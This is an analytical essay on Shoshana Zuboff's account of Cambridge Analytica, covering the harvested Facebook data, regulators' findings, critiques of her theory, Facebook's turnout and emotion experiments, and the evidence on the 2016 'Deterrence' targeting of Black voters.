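# Shoshana Zuboff on Cambridge Analytica and the Behavioral Microtargeting of Voters

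## What did Cambridge Analytica do, and what did Christopher Wylie reveal?

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material to predict and shape behavior for profit. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she treats Cambridge Analytica as an example of a political firm using these commercial methods on voters.

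Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that worked in American elections from 2014 until it went bankrupt in May 2018. In March 2018, its former research director, Christopher Wylie, told the *Observer* in London and the *New York Times* that the firm had harvested tens of millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' consent and used them to profile American voters psychologically. Facebook lost more than $100 billion in market value within days, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress about the matter.

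### The firm

Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL Group, was a British contractor that worked for the US and UK militaries and sold campaign services to politicians, many of them in developing countries. Wylie (2018), in *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described Cambridge Analytica as SCL's American front, with no employees of its own, work done by SCL staff, and money from Robert Mercer, a New York billionaire and Republican donor. Mercer put in $15 million, according to The New Daily's *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), which carried the *New York Times* report. Alexander Nix, whom Wylie described as a British salesman with no background in psychology or technology, ran both Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections, the SCL company that owned a share of Cambridge Analytica. Steve Bannon, later Donald Trump's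 chief strategist, was vice president.

Bannon also chose the name. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Wylie told British MPs that Nix noticed Bannon liked universities better than Mayfair and set up a fake office in Cambridge for his visits, and that Bannon took the firm for an academic one.

Wylie, a Canadian, joined SCL in June 2013. He told Nix in July 2014 that he wanted to leave, and he wound down his work until the American midterm elections that November. He had been gone for about a year and a half when Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, and for two years when Trump won the presidency, so most of what he says about those two votes is second-hand.

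### How the method was meant to work

Microtargeting means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals, based on data about them. Campaigns did it long before Cambridge Analytica, mostly using age, address, party registration and shopping habits. Psychographic targeting is a form of microtargeting that selects or words messages to suit people's estimated personality traits. In this case the traits came from the five-factor model, the standard model of personality, which describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

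Psychologists normally measure these traits with a questionnaire, but no campaign can get every voter to fill one out. An alternative came from Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, of the Psychometrics Centre at the University of Cambridge, who had worked with colleagues on predicting personality from the pages that people "like" on Facebook. Kosinski and his co-authors showed that likes could also be used to predict political views and sexual orientation, and they warned that the technique could harm people.

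The most detailed public account of how the firm used this research is *Opinion of the Commission* (December 2019), by Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. In one of his examples, likes for rap and hip-hop, George W. Bush and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could indicate that someone was conservative and conventional. The researchers asserted that their algorithm could judge a person better than colleagues, friends or even a spouse could, and it did better the more pages the person had liked.

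The procedure starts with people who do fill in the questionnaire and who also hand over their likes. For each of them the analyst has a measured trait, say extraversion, and a long row of ones and zeros for the pages the person has or has not liked. The simplest model that connects the two is a weighted sum:

estimated trait = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x₁ is 1 if the person liked the first page and 0 otherwise, and so on through n pages. A computer searches for the weights b that bring the estimates as close as possible to the questionnaire scores. It can then use those weights to estimate a stranger's extraversion from likes alone. A single like is very weak evidence, but a few dozen together may be informative. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge psychologist who did this work for the firm, attached a confidence level to each score and generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted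 a score.

The Facebook profiles were then matched to the electoral roll by name, date of birth and location, because a campaign could use a personality score only if it was linked to someone who could vote. The resulting voter file listed names and addresses with predicted traits, likely party and voting frequency. A campaign could use the file to find clusters of similar people and write an advertisement for each cluster.

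Wylie gave the MPs an example of this last step. He said that people who score high on both openness and neuroticism are more prone to conspiratorial thinking. A campaign that can identify these people in its data can repeatedly show them stories, for instance that President Obama had moved troops into Texas to stay for a third term, until they wonder why the television news isn't covering it. Experiments have directly tested whether messages fitted to personality in this way change anyone's vote, which is a separate question from whether likes predict personality.

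### Kogan's app and the numbers

According to Wylie, SCL first dealt with Stillwell and Kosinski, but the talks ended when Kosinski asked for $500,000 and half the royalties. Kogan offered to do the job if SCL paid the costs. He also had an existing Facebook app that could still collect data from its users' friends. Facebook had for years let app makers collect data from their users and from all those users' friends, even friends who had never used the app. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop this, but it gave existing apps another year under the old rules.

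Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), in May 2014, and on June 4 it signed a contract with SCL Elections covering 11 US states. That summer a survey company recruited Americans, in four waves, to answer questions for a few dollars each and then connect their Facebook accounts. Half of them at first refused to connect, so the organizers added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information." But the app took each user's Facebook ID, which leads straight to the profile, and the names of the user's friends. A second contract in January 2015 added the other 39 states, and that spring GSR also handed over the data Kogan had used to train the model.

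Press reports and official documents give very different totals, largely because they count different things. Phillips puts the American quiz takers at 250,000 to 270,000 and their friends at 50 to 65 million, or roughly two hundred friends per quiz taker. The *New York Times* reported more than 50 million profiles. Facebook later estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found that the data shared with SCL eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters, which is the number that mattered to a campaign.

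That figure undercuts some of the firm's advertising. Nix said in October 2016 that Cambridge Analytica modeled the personality of every American adult, some 230 million people, and the firm's marketing promised over 5,000 data points on each. In the seized material, the ICO found evidence that in September 2015 the databases held voter files and consumer records on 160 million people, bought from ordinary data brokers, and psychographic scores on 30 million, with ten data points each.

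### What Wylie said, and how he knew it

Parts of the story were public well before 2018. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using a firm that held Facebook data taken without consent. Facebook demanded that Kogan and the firm delete the data, and it accepted their assurances. Nix signed a certificate of deletion as late as April 2017. The ICO found that the firm's staff searched for the data in early 2016 and ran deletion scripts in April 2017, but were unsure how well the deletion had worked. Wylie also told the MPs that deleting the profiles leaves the model built from them intact.

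Wylie began talking to the *Guardian*'s Carole Cadwalladr, at first anonymously, soon after Trump's inauguration. On March 16, 2018, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica. Morris (2018) noted in *Cambridge Analytica suspended from Facebook* that the announcement seemed timed to get ahead of the newspapers, which published the next day. Channel 4 News followed with undercover film of Nix boasting about bribery stings and honey traps. Wylie appeared before the British MPs on March 27 and before the US Senate Judiciary Committee on May 16. His book, *Mindf\*ck: Cambridge Analytica and the Plot to Break America*, came out in October 2019.

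Wylie told the press, in a phrase that stuck, that the firm had built models to "target their inner demons." He told the Senate committee that the firm looked for mental and emotional vulnerabilities in narrow groups of Americans and tried to activate neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. He knew the research program behind this, which the firm called Project Ripon, first-hand because he helped set it up, and he gave the MPs contracts, invoices and emails to prove it. Nix had told the same MPs a month earlier that GSR had supplied no data. The documents contradicted him, and both regulators later confirmed the arrangement with Kogan.

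Other charges rest on documents Wylie saw or on what people told him. He told the senators that the firm sold "voter disengagement" in the United States and that he understood the targets to be African Americans. He had read internal documents that mentioned the tactic but took no part in such projects. He also said he had never worked directly on any of the firm's American campaigns.

Wylie sat in on meetings and calls between SCL and Lukoil, a Russian oil company, and Nix told him by email that he was passing Wylie's paper on the American project to Lukoil's chief executive. Wylie inferred from this and from Kogan's research in St Petersburg that Russian intelligence could have learned of the data and gained access to it. He added that he was not accusing Nix or Kogan of knowingly colluding with Russia, and that he could not say whether any data had reached Lukoil.

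Wylie's claims about Brexit went furthest beyond what he had seen. Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union, spent 40 percent of its budget on AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had built software for SCL. Wylie told the MPs it was "incredibly reasonable" to say that AggregateIQ played a very significant part in the result. He based this on conversations with its staff, the high response rates he remembered from its advertisements in America, and the boasts of Vote Leave's director, Dominic Cummings, but he conceded that he did not know the Brexit work closely.

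### What the regulators found

The FTC concluded that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz takers, and it ordered the firm to delete the Facebook data and everything derived from them. Its factual findings call for caution because the bankrupt firm never answered the complaint, so the commissioners took the allegations as true under FTC rules, and nobody cross-examined a witness. The ICO's work is the better check. Its investigators examined 31 servers, 42 computers and more than 300,000 documents, and they reached much the same account of the app, the contract and the matching of voters.

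The ICO was less impressed by the science. SCL's analysts had mostly downloaded free, widely used software libraries and tested the standard models in them to see which predicted best, and the ICO saw no proprietary technology. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Emails showed that the firm's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were saying in public.

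The ICO found that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, in which they analyzed UK Independence Party membership data for another campaign group, Leave.EU. The data Kogan had passed on could not have helped, because it covered American voters. AggregateIQ had used Facebook's standard advertising tools with data that Vote Leave supplied. These findings rule out the idea that harvested profiles swung the Brexit vote. They do not address Wylie's separate allegation that Vote Leave broke the spending limits, which was a question for the Electoral Commission.

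The firm's role in the American campaigns is harder to establish. Cruz paid the firm $5.8 million, and AggregateIQ worked with SCL on campaign software during the 2016 primaries. Cambridge Analytica joined the Trump campaign that August, and the campaign paid it for voter data in September, October and November. Nix said on the undercover film that the firm had run all of Trump's digital campaign. The New York Review of Books argued instead that Facebook's real influence on the race came through the campaign's legal use of the platform's ordinary marketing tools, which were open to any advertiser.

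The ICO thought the project's final purpose was probably targeted advertising, and it suspected that some of Kogan's data, or models built on them, were used in the 2016 presidential race. It also found signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to the Republican National Committee's data. But it could not determine from the digital evidence whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

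People on both sides then overstated the ICO's findings. The former MP Ian Lucas wrote in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020) that the regulator had "finally confirmed" the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump, when it had recorded only a suspicion. The International Institute of Communications, a policy forum, made the opposite mistake in its headline, *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020). The ICO had reported poor data practices that would probably have led to further action against the firm had it stayed in business, and the FTC had already found that the firm obtained the data by deceit.

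## How did Zuboff fit the case into her theory?

Zuboff gives Cambridge Analytica only a few pages in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She discusses the firm in chapter 9, after describing at length how commercial companies use the same methods, to show what happens when someone applies those methods to voters. Readers need a few terms from the earlier chapters to judge how much the example proves.

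### From leftover data to intervention

Search engine companies use some of the data on what people type and click to improve search results. Zuboff doesn't object to that. She focuses on the data beyond what the service needs, which she calls behavioral surplus. Companies feed this surplus into machine-learning systems to make prediction products, which are estimates of what a person will do "now, soon, and later," and sell them to other businesses, which are the real customers. Zuboff considers users the source of the raw material, and rejects the saying that users of a free service are the product.

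Zuboff argues that Google worked out this business first and that Facebook and others followed. Competition then pushed them all toward better predictions. Collecting more data (scale) helped up to a point, after which the companies needed more kinds of data (scope). They looked for it outside the browser, in homes, cars and streets, and within the person, in personality, moods, emotions and vulnerabilities. She calls the second direction depth. She calls turning any such experience into data rendition, so estimating a stranger's neuroticism from Facebook likes is rendition from the depths.

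The last step is action, in which a company intervenes to shape the behavior it wants to predict. Zuboff reasons that this is the surest way to predict what people will do, and economies of action are the resulting gains in certainty. She takes three techniques for intervening from interviews with scientists and engineers.

Tuning means adjusting the cues around a choice so that people lean toward one option. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told Zuboff that his company designs automatic digital nudges toward the behavior it favors, and that even if only 5 percent of people respond, those people have done something they otherwise wouldn't have. Herding means controlling a person's situation so that the alternatives disappear, as when a company remotely shuts down the car of a driver who is late with an insurance payment. Conditioning, an idea from the Harvard psychologist B.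 F. Skinner, means rewarding selected behavior until people repeat it. The chief data scientist of a Silicon Valley education company described "data pellets" that reward the app's users roughly as grain rewarded Skinner's pigeons.

The drugstore example shows a problem with the definition, because an intervention can raise sales without making anyone more predictable. Suppose a model gives a customer a 10 percent chance of buying sunscreen, and a well-timed coupon raises it to 50 percent. The coupon raises expected sales but makes the customer harder to predict, since a prediction of "no sale" would have been right 90 percent of the time without it and is now right only half the time. Zuboff treats profit and certainty as the same because she has in mind the extreme case, which she calls "guaranteed outcomes," where the chance is close to 100 percent and the two coincide. In less extreme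 cases, an intervention can be profitable or effective without producing certainty. A campaign that moves one voter in twenty may win a close state without guaranteeing anybody's vote.

### The passage in chapter 9

Chapter 9 is about rendition from the depths, and it uses IBM as a business example before turning to Cambridge Analytica. In early 2015 IBM began selling a personality service that scored people on the five-factor model and on twelve "needs," including love. In one advertising experiment on Twitter, IBM got significantly more clicks by targeting people high in openness and low in neuroticism.

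Zuboff then introduces Cambridge Analytica as one of the "personality mercenaries" who moved into this market. She presents Nix's claims about Brexit and about having thousands of data points per adult as boasts, which was wise, given what the ICO found after her book came out. The methods could also go back from politics into commerce as easily as they had come. Zuboff notes that just after the 2016 election, the firm's chief revenue officer told car dealers, in their trade magazine, that the same methods would show how each customer wants to be sold to.

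Zuboff relies mainly on Wylie, whose "inner demons" statement she calls "a précis of the surveillance capitalist project." The statement closely follows the sequence in her theory. Taking the profiles is extraction, the models yield predictions, and the inner demons are what a company finds in the depths and then acts on. The public was outraged, but she thought it had missed how ordinary these practices were. Cambridge Analytica had "merely reoriented" the machinery from commercial markets toward guaranteed outcomes in politics.

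Zuboff insists that the target should be an economic arrangement rather than any one company or technology. If she is right, closing Cambridge Analytica changed very little. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), an article for a labor journal, she adds that because people created the arrangement, democracies can restrain or even outlaw it.

Zuboff lists secrecy among the traits Cambridge Analytica shared with the industry. The firm's operations depended on people not noticing them, and she quotes Wylie's remark that this is worse than bullying, because the victim of a bully at least knows what is happening.

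Zuboff also credits the firm with economies of action, though she doesn't say which of the techniques she describes it used. An advertisement worded for an anxious reader is closest to tuning, because it changes a cue and leaves the voter free to scroll past. She describes herding as coming near to certainty, but nothing known about Cambridge Analytica resembles herding of the kind that stops a car from starting. "Guaranteed outcomes" are therefore much more than the method could deliver, even as she describes it.

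Zuboff's main evidence that the firm's practices were routine is a confidential Facebook document that The Intercept (2018) obtained and described on April 13, four weeks after Wylie went public. In it, Facebook offered to let advertisers target people by how they would behave, what they would buy and what they would think. Zuboff is most interested in a service called "loyalty prediction," in which Facebook identifies people "at risk" of leaving a brand so that the brand can target them with advertisements to keep them. The system behind the service made more than six million predictions a second.

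According to MIT Technology Review, Facebook replied that, like many other ad platforms, it used machine learning to show the right ad to the right person. In defending itself this way, Facebook conceded most of Zuboff's argument, since her point was that the practice is normal.

The document supports the rest of her comparison less well. The system used data that included location, devices, Wi-Fi networks, video viewing, affinities and friendships. These data are intimate, but neither Zuboff nor MIT Technology Review mentions personality scores. The document is therefore good evidence that Facebook sold predictions and invited intervention, and weaker evidence that it based those predictions on users' personalities. Facebook and Cambridge Analytica shared a purpose, but Facebook drew on data from its own service, whereas Kogan's app had deceived its users about what it took. The document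 was also a sales pitch, so it deserves some of the caution that Nix's sales pitches do.

### Google and the Obama campaigns

Zuboff believes Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive at the time of the 2008 election, brought these commercial methods into politics, not Wylie. She writes that Schmidt "first pried open this Pandora's box" and points out that Wylie had some of his early training under Barack Obama's director of targeting.

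Chapter 4 gives the evidence for this. In 2008 Schmidt played a leading role in organizing the Obama campaign's data teams. The media scholars Daniel Kreiss and Philip Howard found that the campaign compiled data on more than 250 million Americans, including what they did on its website and on Facebook. Every weekend it remodeled the electorate in each battleground state. One consultant told the journalist Sasha Issenberg that the campaign had known whom people would vote for before they decided. In 2012 Schmidt personally oversaw the turnout system on election night, and the campaign gave undecided voters a "persuasion score" for how easily it could win them over. Jim Rutenberg of the *New York Times* thought the campaign kept quiet about its methods partly to protect its advantage over the other side and partly because voters might not like them.

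Zuboff argues that Google gave politicians a reason to leave it alone by showing them that its kind of prediction could win elections. She counts this as one of four "fortifications" around the business. The others were lobbying, money for friendly research, and a steady exchange of staff with the government. By April 2016, 197 people had moved from government jobs to Google and its affiliates, lawyers and lobbyists, and 61 had gone the other way.

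The persuasion score is her best evidence here. It is a prediction about an individual, made so that someone can act on it, and it was in use two years before Kogan signed his contract. But none of the accounts she quotes describes the Obama campaigns estimating anyone's personality, and Cambridge Analytica's plan to do that is the reason she discusses it in chapter 9. Her argument also depends heavily on Schmidt. He was clearly important to these campaigns, but that doesn't mean they would have gone without behavioral data if he had not been involved.

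Rob Lucas, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, uses the same history to explain the scandal. Obama's people pioneered data-heavy microtargeting to great advantage, he writes, and hardly anyone in the establishment minded. The alarm came when data scientists, including some of the same people, went to work for Trump and Vote Leave. He suspects that people tolerate huge stores of personal data as long as someone they identify with controls them.

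That seems fair as a comment on much of the public reaction. It is less fair to Zuboff, who had told the Obama story herself, in unflattering terms, five chapters before she came to Trump's consultants. Her language does get darker when she reaches Cambridge Analytica, but her objection to predicting and steering voters without their knowledge applies whoever wins, so it covers 2012 as well as 2016.

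### Can a plan show the power of a method?

Zuboff says that many questions remain unanswered about the firm's actual political impact and the legality of what it did, and that she is interested only in how the case illuminates "the power of surveillance capitalism's mechanisms." She goes further at the end of the passage, writing that regardless of the firm's competence or its effect on any vote, its plotting and planning are evidence of the pivotal role of "rendition from the depths" in predicting and modifying behavior.

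Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Surveillance capitalist companies collect data about people, down to their personalities, in order to predict and shape what they do.
2. They do this routinely and mostly out of sight.
3. Cambridge Analytica set out to do the same to voters, using Facebook data.
4. So Cambridge Analytica turned an existing commercial machinery to political ends.
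5. So the case shows the power of that machinery, whether or not the firm was any good at using it.

Step 4 is reasonable, allowing for the doubts about the leaked document. Step 5 is harder to accept. Robert Mercer's $15 million shows what he wanted and what he thought might work, but it isn't evidence that the methods worked, just as a farmer's decision to hire a dowser isn't evidence that dowsing finds water.

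A good reply is that most of what Zuboff says about the case doesn't depend on whether the firm influenced votes. The aims, the secrecy and the borrowing of methods from commerce were all real. The firm also got the profiles, and most of the people in them had never opened Kogan's app. The ability to find out about people without asking them is a kind of power too, and the firm undoubtedly had it. If "power" is meant in this sense, step 5 holds.

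Zuboff reasons the same way in chapter 7. She admits that the field is "plagued by hyperbole" and that projections often exceed results, but she still treats the planning and investment as a turning point because they show what the companies are trying to build.

The reply can't establish power in the other sense, the power to change how people vote, because a plan to do that is no evidence that anyone can. Zuboff would need other evidence for that, and she offers some in her next chapter, mainly Facebook's experiments on its own users.

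Cambridge Analytica's competence also matters to Zuboff's theory for another reason. She argues that companies seek data about personality because data from the depths are highly predictive and therefore lucrative. If personality models in general worked as poorly on strangers as the ICO suspected Cambridge Analytica's did, competition should push companies away from such data, and her account of where the industry is heading would be wrong. She can correctly answer that Facebook has far better data than Kogan ever had, but then her argument depends on Facebook, and Cambridge Analytica is only an illustration.

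### Does the theory explain the case?

The writer Evgeny Morozov is much less impressed with Zuboff's theory. His long review essay *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019) describes Cambridge Analytica's staff only as "hapless" and concentrates on criticizing the theory. He can accept the book as a description of how Google and Facebook fight over data, but he objects to the much larger claim that surveillance capitalism is now the dominant form of capitalism, with its own imperatives that override the old ones. Morozov argues that Zuboff asserts this without demonstrating it and fills the gaps with circular reasoning, in which surveillance capitalists extract data and modify behavior because surveillance capitalism requires it.

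His simpler explanation is that technology companies, like all companies, want to secure long-term profits. They try to outgrow their rivals, push costs onto others and use political influence, and they collect data or steer behavior when that helps. His example is Uber, which lost billions of dollars a year and did not depend on advertising. Investors kept funding it because they hoped it would beat its competitors, which a theory centered on behavioral surplus does not easily explain. He also complains that Zuboff draws her conclusions from what executives say, which leads her to find novelty where there is none.

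Cambridge Analytica is an awkward case for the larger claim because Mercer and Bannon wanted to win elections, not compete for surveillance revenue. Zuboff herself writes that the firm was after data to advance its owner's political aims. On Morozov's view, the case needs no explanation beyond the fact that some rich and ambitious people bought a tool they had heard was good.

But the tool had to exist before anyone could buy it, and on this point Zuboff has the stronger argument. "Companies want profits" is true of Uber and of a bakery. It doesn't explain why, by 2014, a company held records of what a large part of the American electorate had liked and let app makers take the data of people's friends, or why there was a market for finely targeted advertisements alongside it. Her account of behavioral surplus does explain this. That explanation requires only the modest version of her theory,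 which Morozov can accept, and the case doesn't support the grand version.

Morozov also says that Zuboff's real worry is the modification of behavior. She doesn't object to surveillance as such, because the kinder capitalism she hoped for, with Apple as its model, would also collect people's data and use it to improve the service. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether Cambridge Analytica could modify anyone's behavior, and her decision to leave that question aside weakens her case considerably. She could still object to the taking of the profiles, which was wrong whatever came of it, but that is close to the ordinary complaint about privacy, which she considers inadequate to what is going on.

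Perhaps her best defense is that secretly trying to manipulate someone is wrong even if the attempt fails, much as attempted fraud is. Wylie's comparison with bullying supports this view, since he was talking about respect for people's agency, not about results. But this moral argument does not strengthen the claim about power.

Rob Lucas criticizes the idea of surplus itself. He argues that data isn't used up, so a company never reaches a point where it has enough and the rest is extra. The same click can improve search results and sell an advertisement. This is a serious problem for Zuboff's history of Google. It hardly affects her account of Cambridge Analytica, because the firm gave Kogan's voters no service that their data could have improved, so all of the data was surplus by any definition. Lucas's related question is more troublesome. If commercial use makes data surplus, what should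 one call data that a government collects for social control? He is thinking of China's social credit system, but one could ask the same about data used by a donor who wants to win an election.

He also doubts that perfect prediction makes sense as a business goal. Consumers have limited money, so a platform that guarantees a sale to one advertiser cannot guarantee the same money to another. The problem is worse with votes because each person has only one per contest, so a company that guaranteed a win to both candidates would be cheating at least one of them.

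Lucas still thinks the term "surveillance capitalism" describes something real, but he worries more about political uses of the data than commercial ones, since a shopper can ignore a creepy advertisement. He asks whether digital gerrymandering for the highest bidder will come next, or the tracking of protesters before they can become a threat. He also thinks Zuboff pays too little attention to the state, which has its own reasons to want such data.

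## What does Zuboff say was done to voters, and on what evidence?

Zuboff makes three claims about voters that need different kinds of evidence. She claims that campaigns targeted people without their knowledge, which documents can prove. She also claims that the targeting changed what those people did, which takes an experiment, or something close to one, to show. And she has come to claim that the targeting decided an election, which also requires evidence that the changes in behavior changed the result.

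It also matters which behavior changed. Persuasion changes whom a person supports, while mobilization changes whether a person votes, and a method that is good at one may be useless at the other. A campaign can also run mobilization in reverse by trying to keep the other side's supporters at home. Keeping an opponent's supporter at home moves the margin by one vote, while winning that supporter over moves it by two.

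### Facebook's two experiments

Zuboff's main experimental evidence, in the book and in several later pieces, is a pair of studies that Facebook ran on its own users. In the one about voting, Facebook randomly divided the adult Americans who used the site on November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, into three groups. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* that about 60 million people saw a message at the top of their News Feed encouraging them to vote. It had a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and up to six pictures of friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures of friends, and 613,000 saw no message.

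People who say they voted may not have, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with faces than among people who saw nothing. The version without faces had no measurable effect. Users were also about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who had seen the message.

From these figures the researchers estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 of them directly and 280,000 through close friends. The direct part is easy to reconstruct. The matched users came from states with about 40 percent of the country's registered voters, so the calculation is

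0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 61,000.

Over four-fifths of the headline number therefore comes from influence between friends, which is harder to measure.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08 percent among users assigned to the messages and 73.91 percent among those assigned to none, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers accounted for who had voted in 2010, the estimated effect rose to 0.24 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated 270,000 extra votes in total. The finding has held up, but the evidence for it is weaker than the large vote totals suggest.

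This is good evidence that Facebook can get people to vote, but the study didn't test whether it can change their choice of candidate, because the message named no candidate and the researchers measured only whether people voted. Facebook also chose the groups at random rather than by personality. Extra votes largely cancel out when they are spread over both parties. If 340,000 extra votes split 55 to 45, the national margin moves by only 34,000.

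Facebook did not run the worrying version of the study, in which a company shows the button only to people it expects to support one party. That could add votes to one side, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. If Zuboff means that a platform has this power, the voting study supports her. Cambridge Analytica never had it, though, because a political consultancy can buy advertisements but cannot rearrange everyone's News Feed.

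The other experiment was about emotions and is best known for the quarrel over consent. Verma (2014), editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules for research on people. He was still concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected informed consent and participants' chance to opt out.

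For a week in January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, experimented on the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Facebook withheld some friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. For control groups, it withheld a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what the users themselves posted.

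Among users who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. Users who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and usually call 0.2 a small effect. In this study, *d* ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that these effects were small but calculated that even 0.001 would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

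The researchers took the wording of the posts as a sign of mood. That may be right, but they did not ask the users how they felt. They also did not study voting or tailor anything to anyone's personality.

Zuboff describes both experiments in stronger terms than the papers support. Before the 2019 European elections she told the Progressive Post, the magazine of a center-left European foundation, that both had successfully used "subliminal cues" and that the researchers had bragged in journals about evading users' awareness. "Subliminal" is a fair description of the emotion study, since users could not notice posts that had been withheld from them. It does not fit the voting study, which showed users a banner announcing Election Day, with a button to press. Those users didn't know they were in an experiment, but that is a separate complaint. Bond and colleagues did not boast about evading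 awareness, and Kramer and colleagues wrote only that people catch emotions from others without being aware of it.

### From "hijacked" elections to a decided one

In the book, Zuboff set aside whether Cambridge Analytica had changed any result. She was less careful in the Progressive Post interview, where she said that the methods used in the Cambridge Analytica case "to hijack our election processes" were the ones companies use every day for commercial ends. "Hijack" suggests taking control, which is more than the book had claimed, and she gave no evidence about votes. She may only have meant what she went on to describe, that people had corrupted political information to trick voters.

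Zuboff (2020) stayed closer to the book in *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*, an essay published in the *New York Times* in January 2020. She called Cambridge Analytica the parasite and surveillance capitalism the host, and again credited the firm only with applying commercial methods to politics. She wrote of "stealth attacks designed to trigger the inner demons of unsuspecting citizens," which describes the attacks' aim rather than their effect. Earlier in the essay, she cited the two Facebook experiments as proof that knowledge about people turns into power over them. Readers may well conclude that the firm had the same success, but Zuboff did not say so.

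Zuboff's position hardened after September 2020, when Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign with details on almost 200 million Americans. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues reported in *Revealed* that an algorithm had sorted millions of voters in 16 battleground states into eight groups for tailored advertising. The campaign called one group "Deterrence," and its chief data scientist later described the group as people the campaign hoped would not vote.

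The Deterrence group included 3.5 million Black Americans. Black people made up 5.4 percent of Wisconsin's population but 17 percent of its Deterrence group. In Georgia, they made up 32 percent of the population and 61 percent of the group. A Cambridge Analytica team worked with Republican National Committee staff on the campaign's digital project.

Within five months, Zuboff was treating the effect as established. *Understanding the Threat of "Surveillance Capitalism"* (Angwin, 2021) contains her written answers to questions from The Markup, a technology news site. Zuboff wrote that the Trump campaign had depressed Black turnout by manipulating people online, and added, "We know the deterrence strategy was effective." She said the public had learned from the Cambridge Analytica case that politicians can lease the commercial machinery.

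Zuboff makes the full argument in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), a long article in *Organization Theory*. She writes without hedging that the campaign targeted Black citizens through hidden mechanisms, that enough of them gave up their vote in response, and that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump." These claims go far beyond those in the book.

Her evidence of the campaign's intentions is strong. A Trump official told the journalists Joshua Green and Sasha Issenberg in 2016, "We have three major voter suppression operations underway." To show the effect, she relies on turnout figures. Black turnout fell from a record 66.6 percent in 2012 to 59.6 percent in 2016. A separate analysis in the *Washington Post* put the fall at 5.3 points in swing states and 4.3 points elsewhere. Channel 4 also looked at one mostly Black precinct in Milwaukee, where the campaign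 had marked 636 of 1,440 potential voters for deterrence. Only 206 of the 636 voted, and turnout in the whole precinct dropped from 75 to 56 percent.

### Why the label does not show an effect

None of these figures shows that advertisements kept people at home. Barack Obama was on the ballot in 2012 but not in 2016, so turnout would probably have fallen from its record whatever Trump's campaign did. If anything, the comparison between states weakens her case, because turnout fell by 4.3 points even where the campaign had little reason to advertise. It fell by about one point more in the swing states, and that difference includes the effects of everything peculiar to them, such as television advertising, the Clinton campaign's own mistakes and changes in voting rules. One point could still matter, because Trump won Michigan by fewer than 11,000 votes, but these figures don't show how much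 of it, if any, came from Facebook.

The Milwaukee figures do not establish that the advertisements reduced turnout. About 32 percent of the marked voters turned out. If the precinct's 56 percent refers to the same 1,440 people, about 75 percent of their unmarked neighbors did. But a campaign that wants to discourage voting has good reason to target people who already seem unlikely to vote, since advertising to habitual voters would waste money. In that case, the gap would have existed without any advertising. To measure the effect, someone would have had to withhold the advertisements from a random part of the group, as Facebook did with the 613,000 users who saw no message.

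It isn't clear what the marked voters saw. Facebook had no public library of political advertisements in 2016, and Rabkin and colleagues concede that they cannot establish how the campaign targeted the Deterrence group without records from Facebook or the campaign. The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* reports that the Trump campaign called the story "fake news" and that an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material.

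The denials are not very convincing either. Brad Parscale, the campaign's digital director, had said he was nearly 100 percent sure it ran no campaigns targeting African Americans. But according to a confidential Cambridge Analytica document seen by Channel 4, the campaign did target them, and spent $55,000 in Georgia alone on a video of Hillary Clinton calling Black youths "super predators." So there is good evidence that the campaign targeted Black voters, but no evidence that isolates the effect on turnout.

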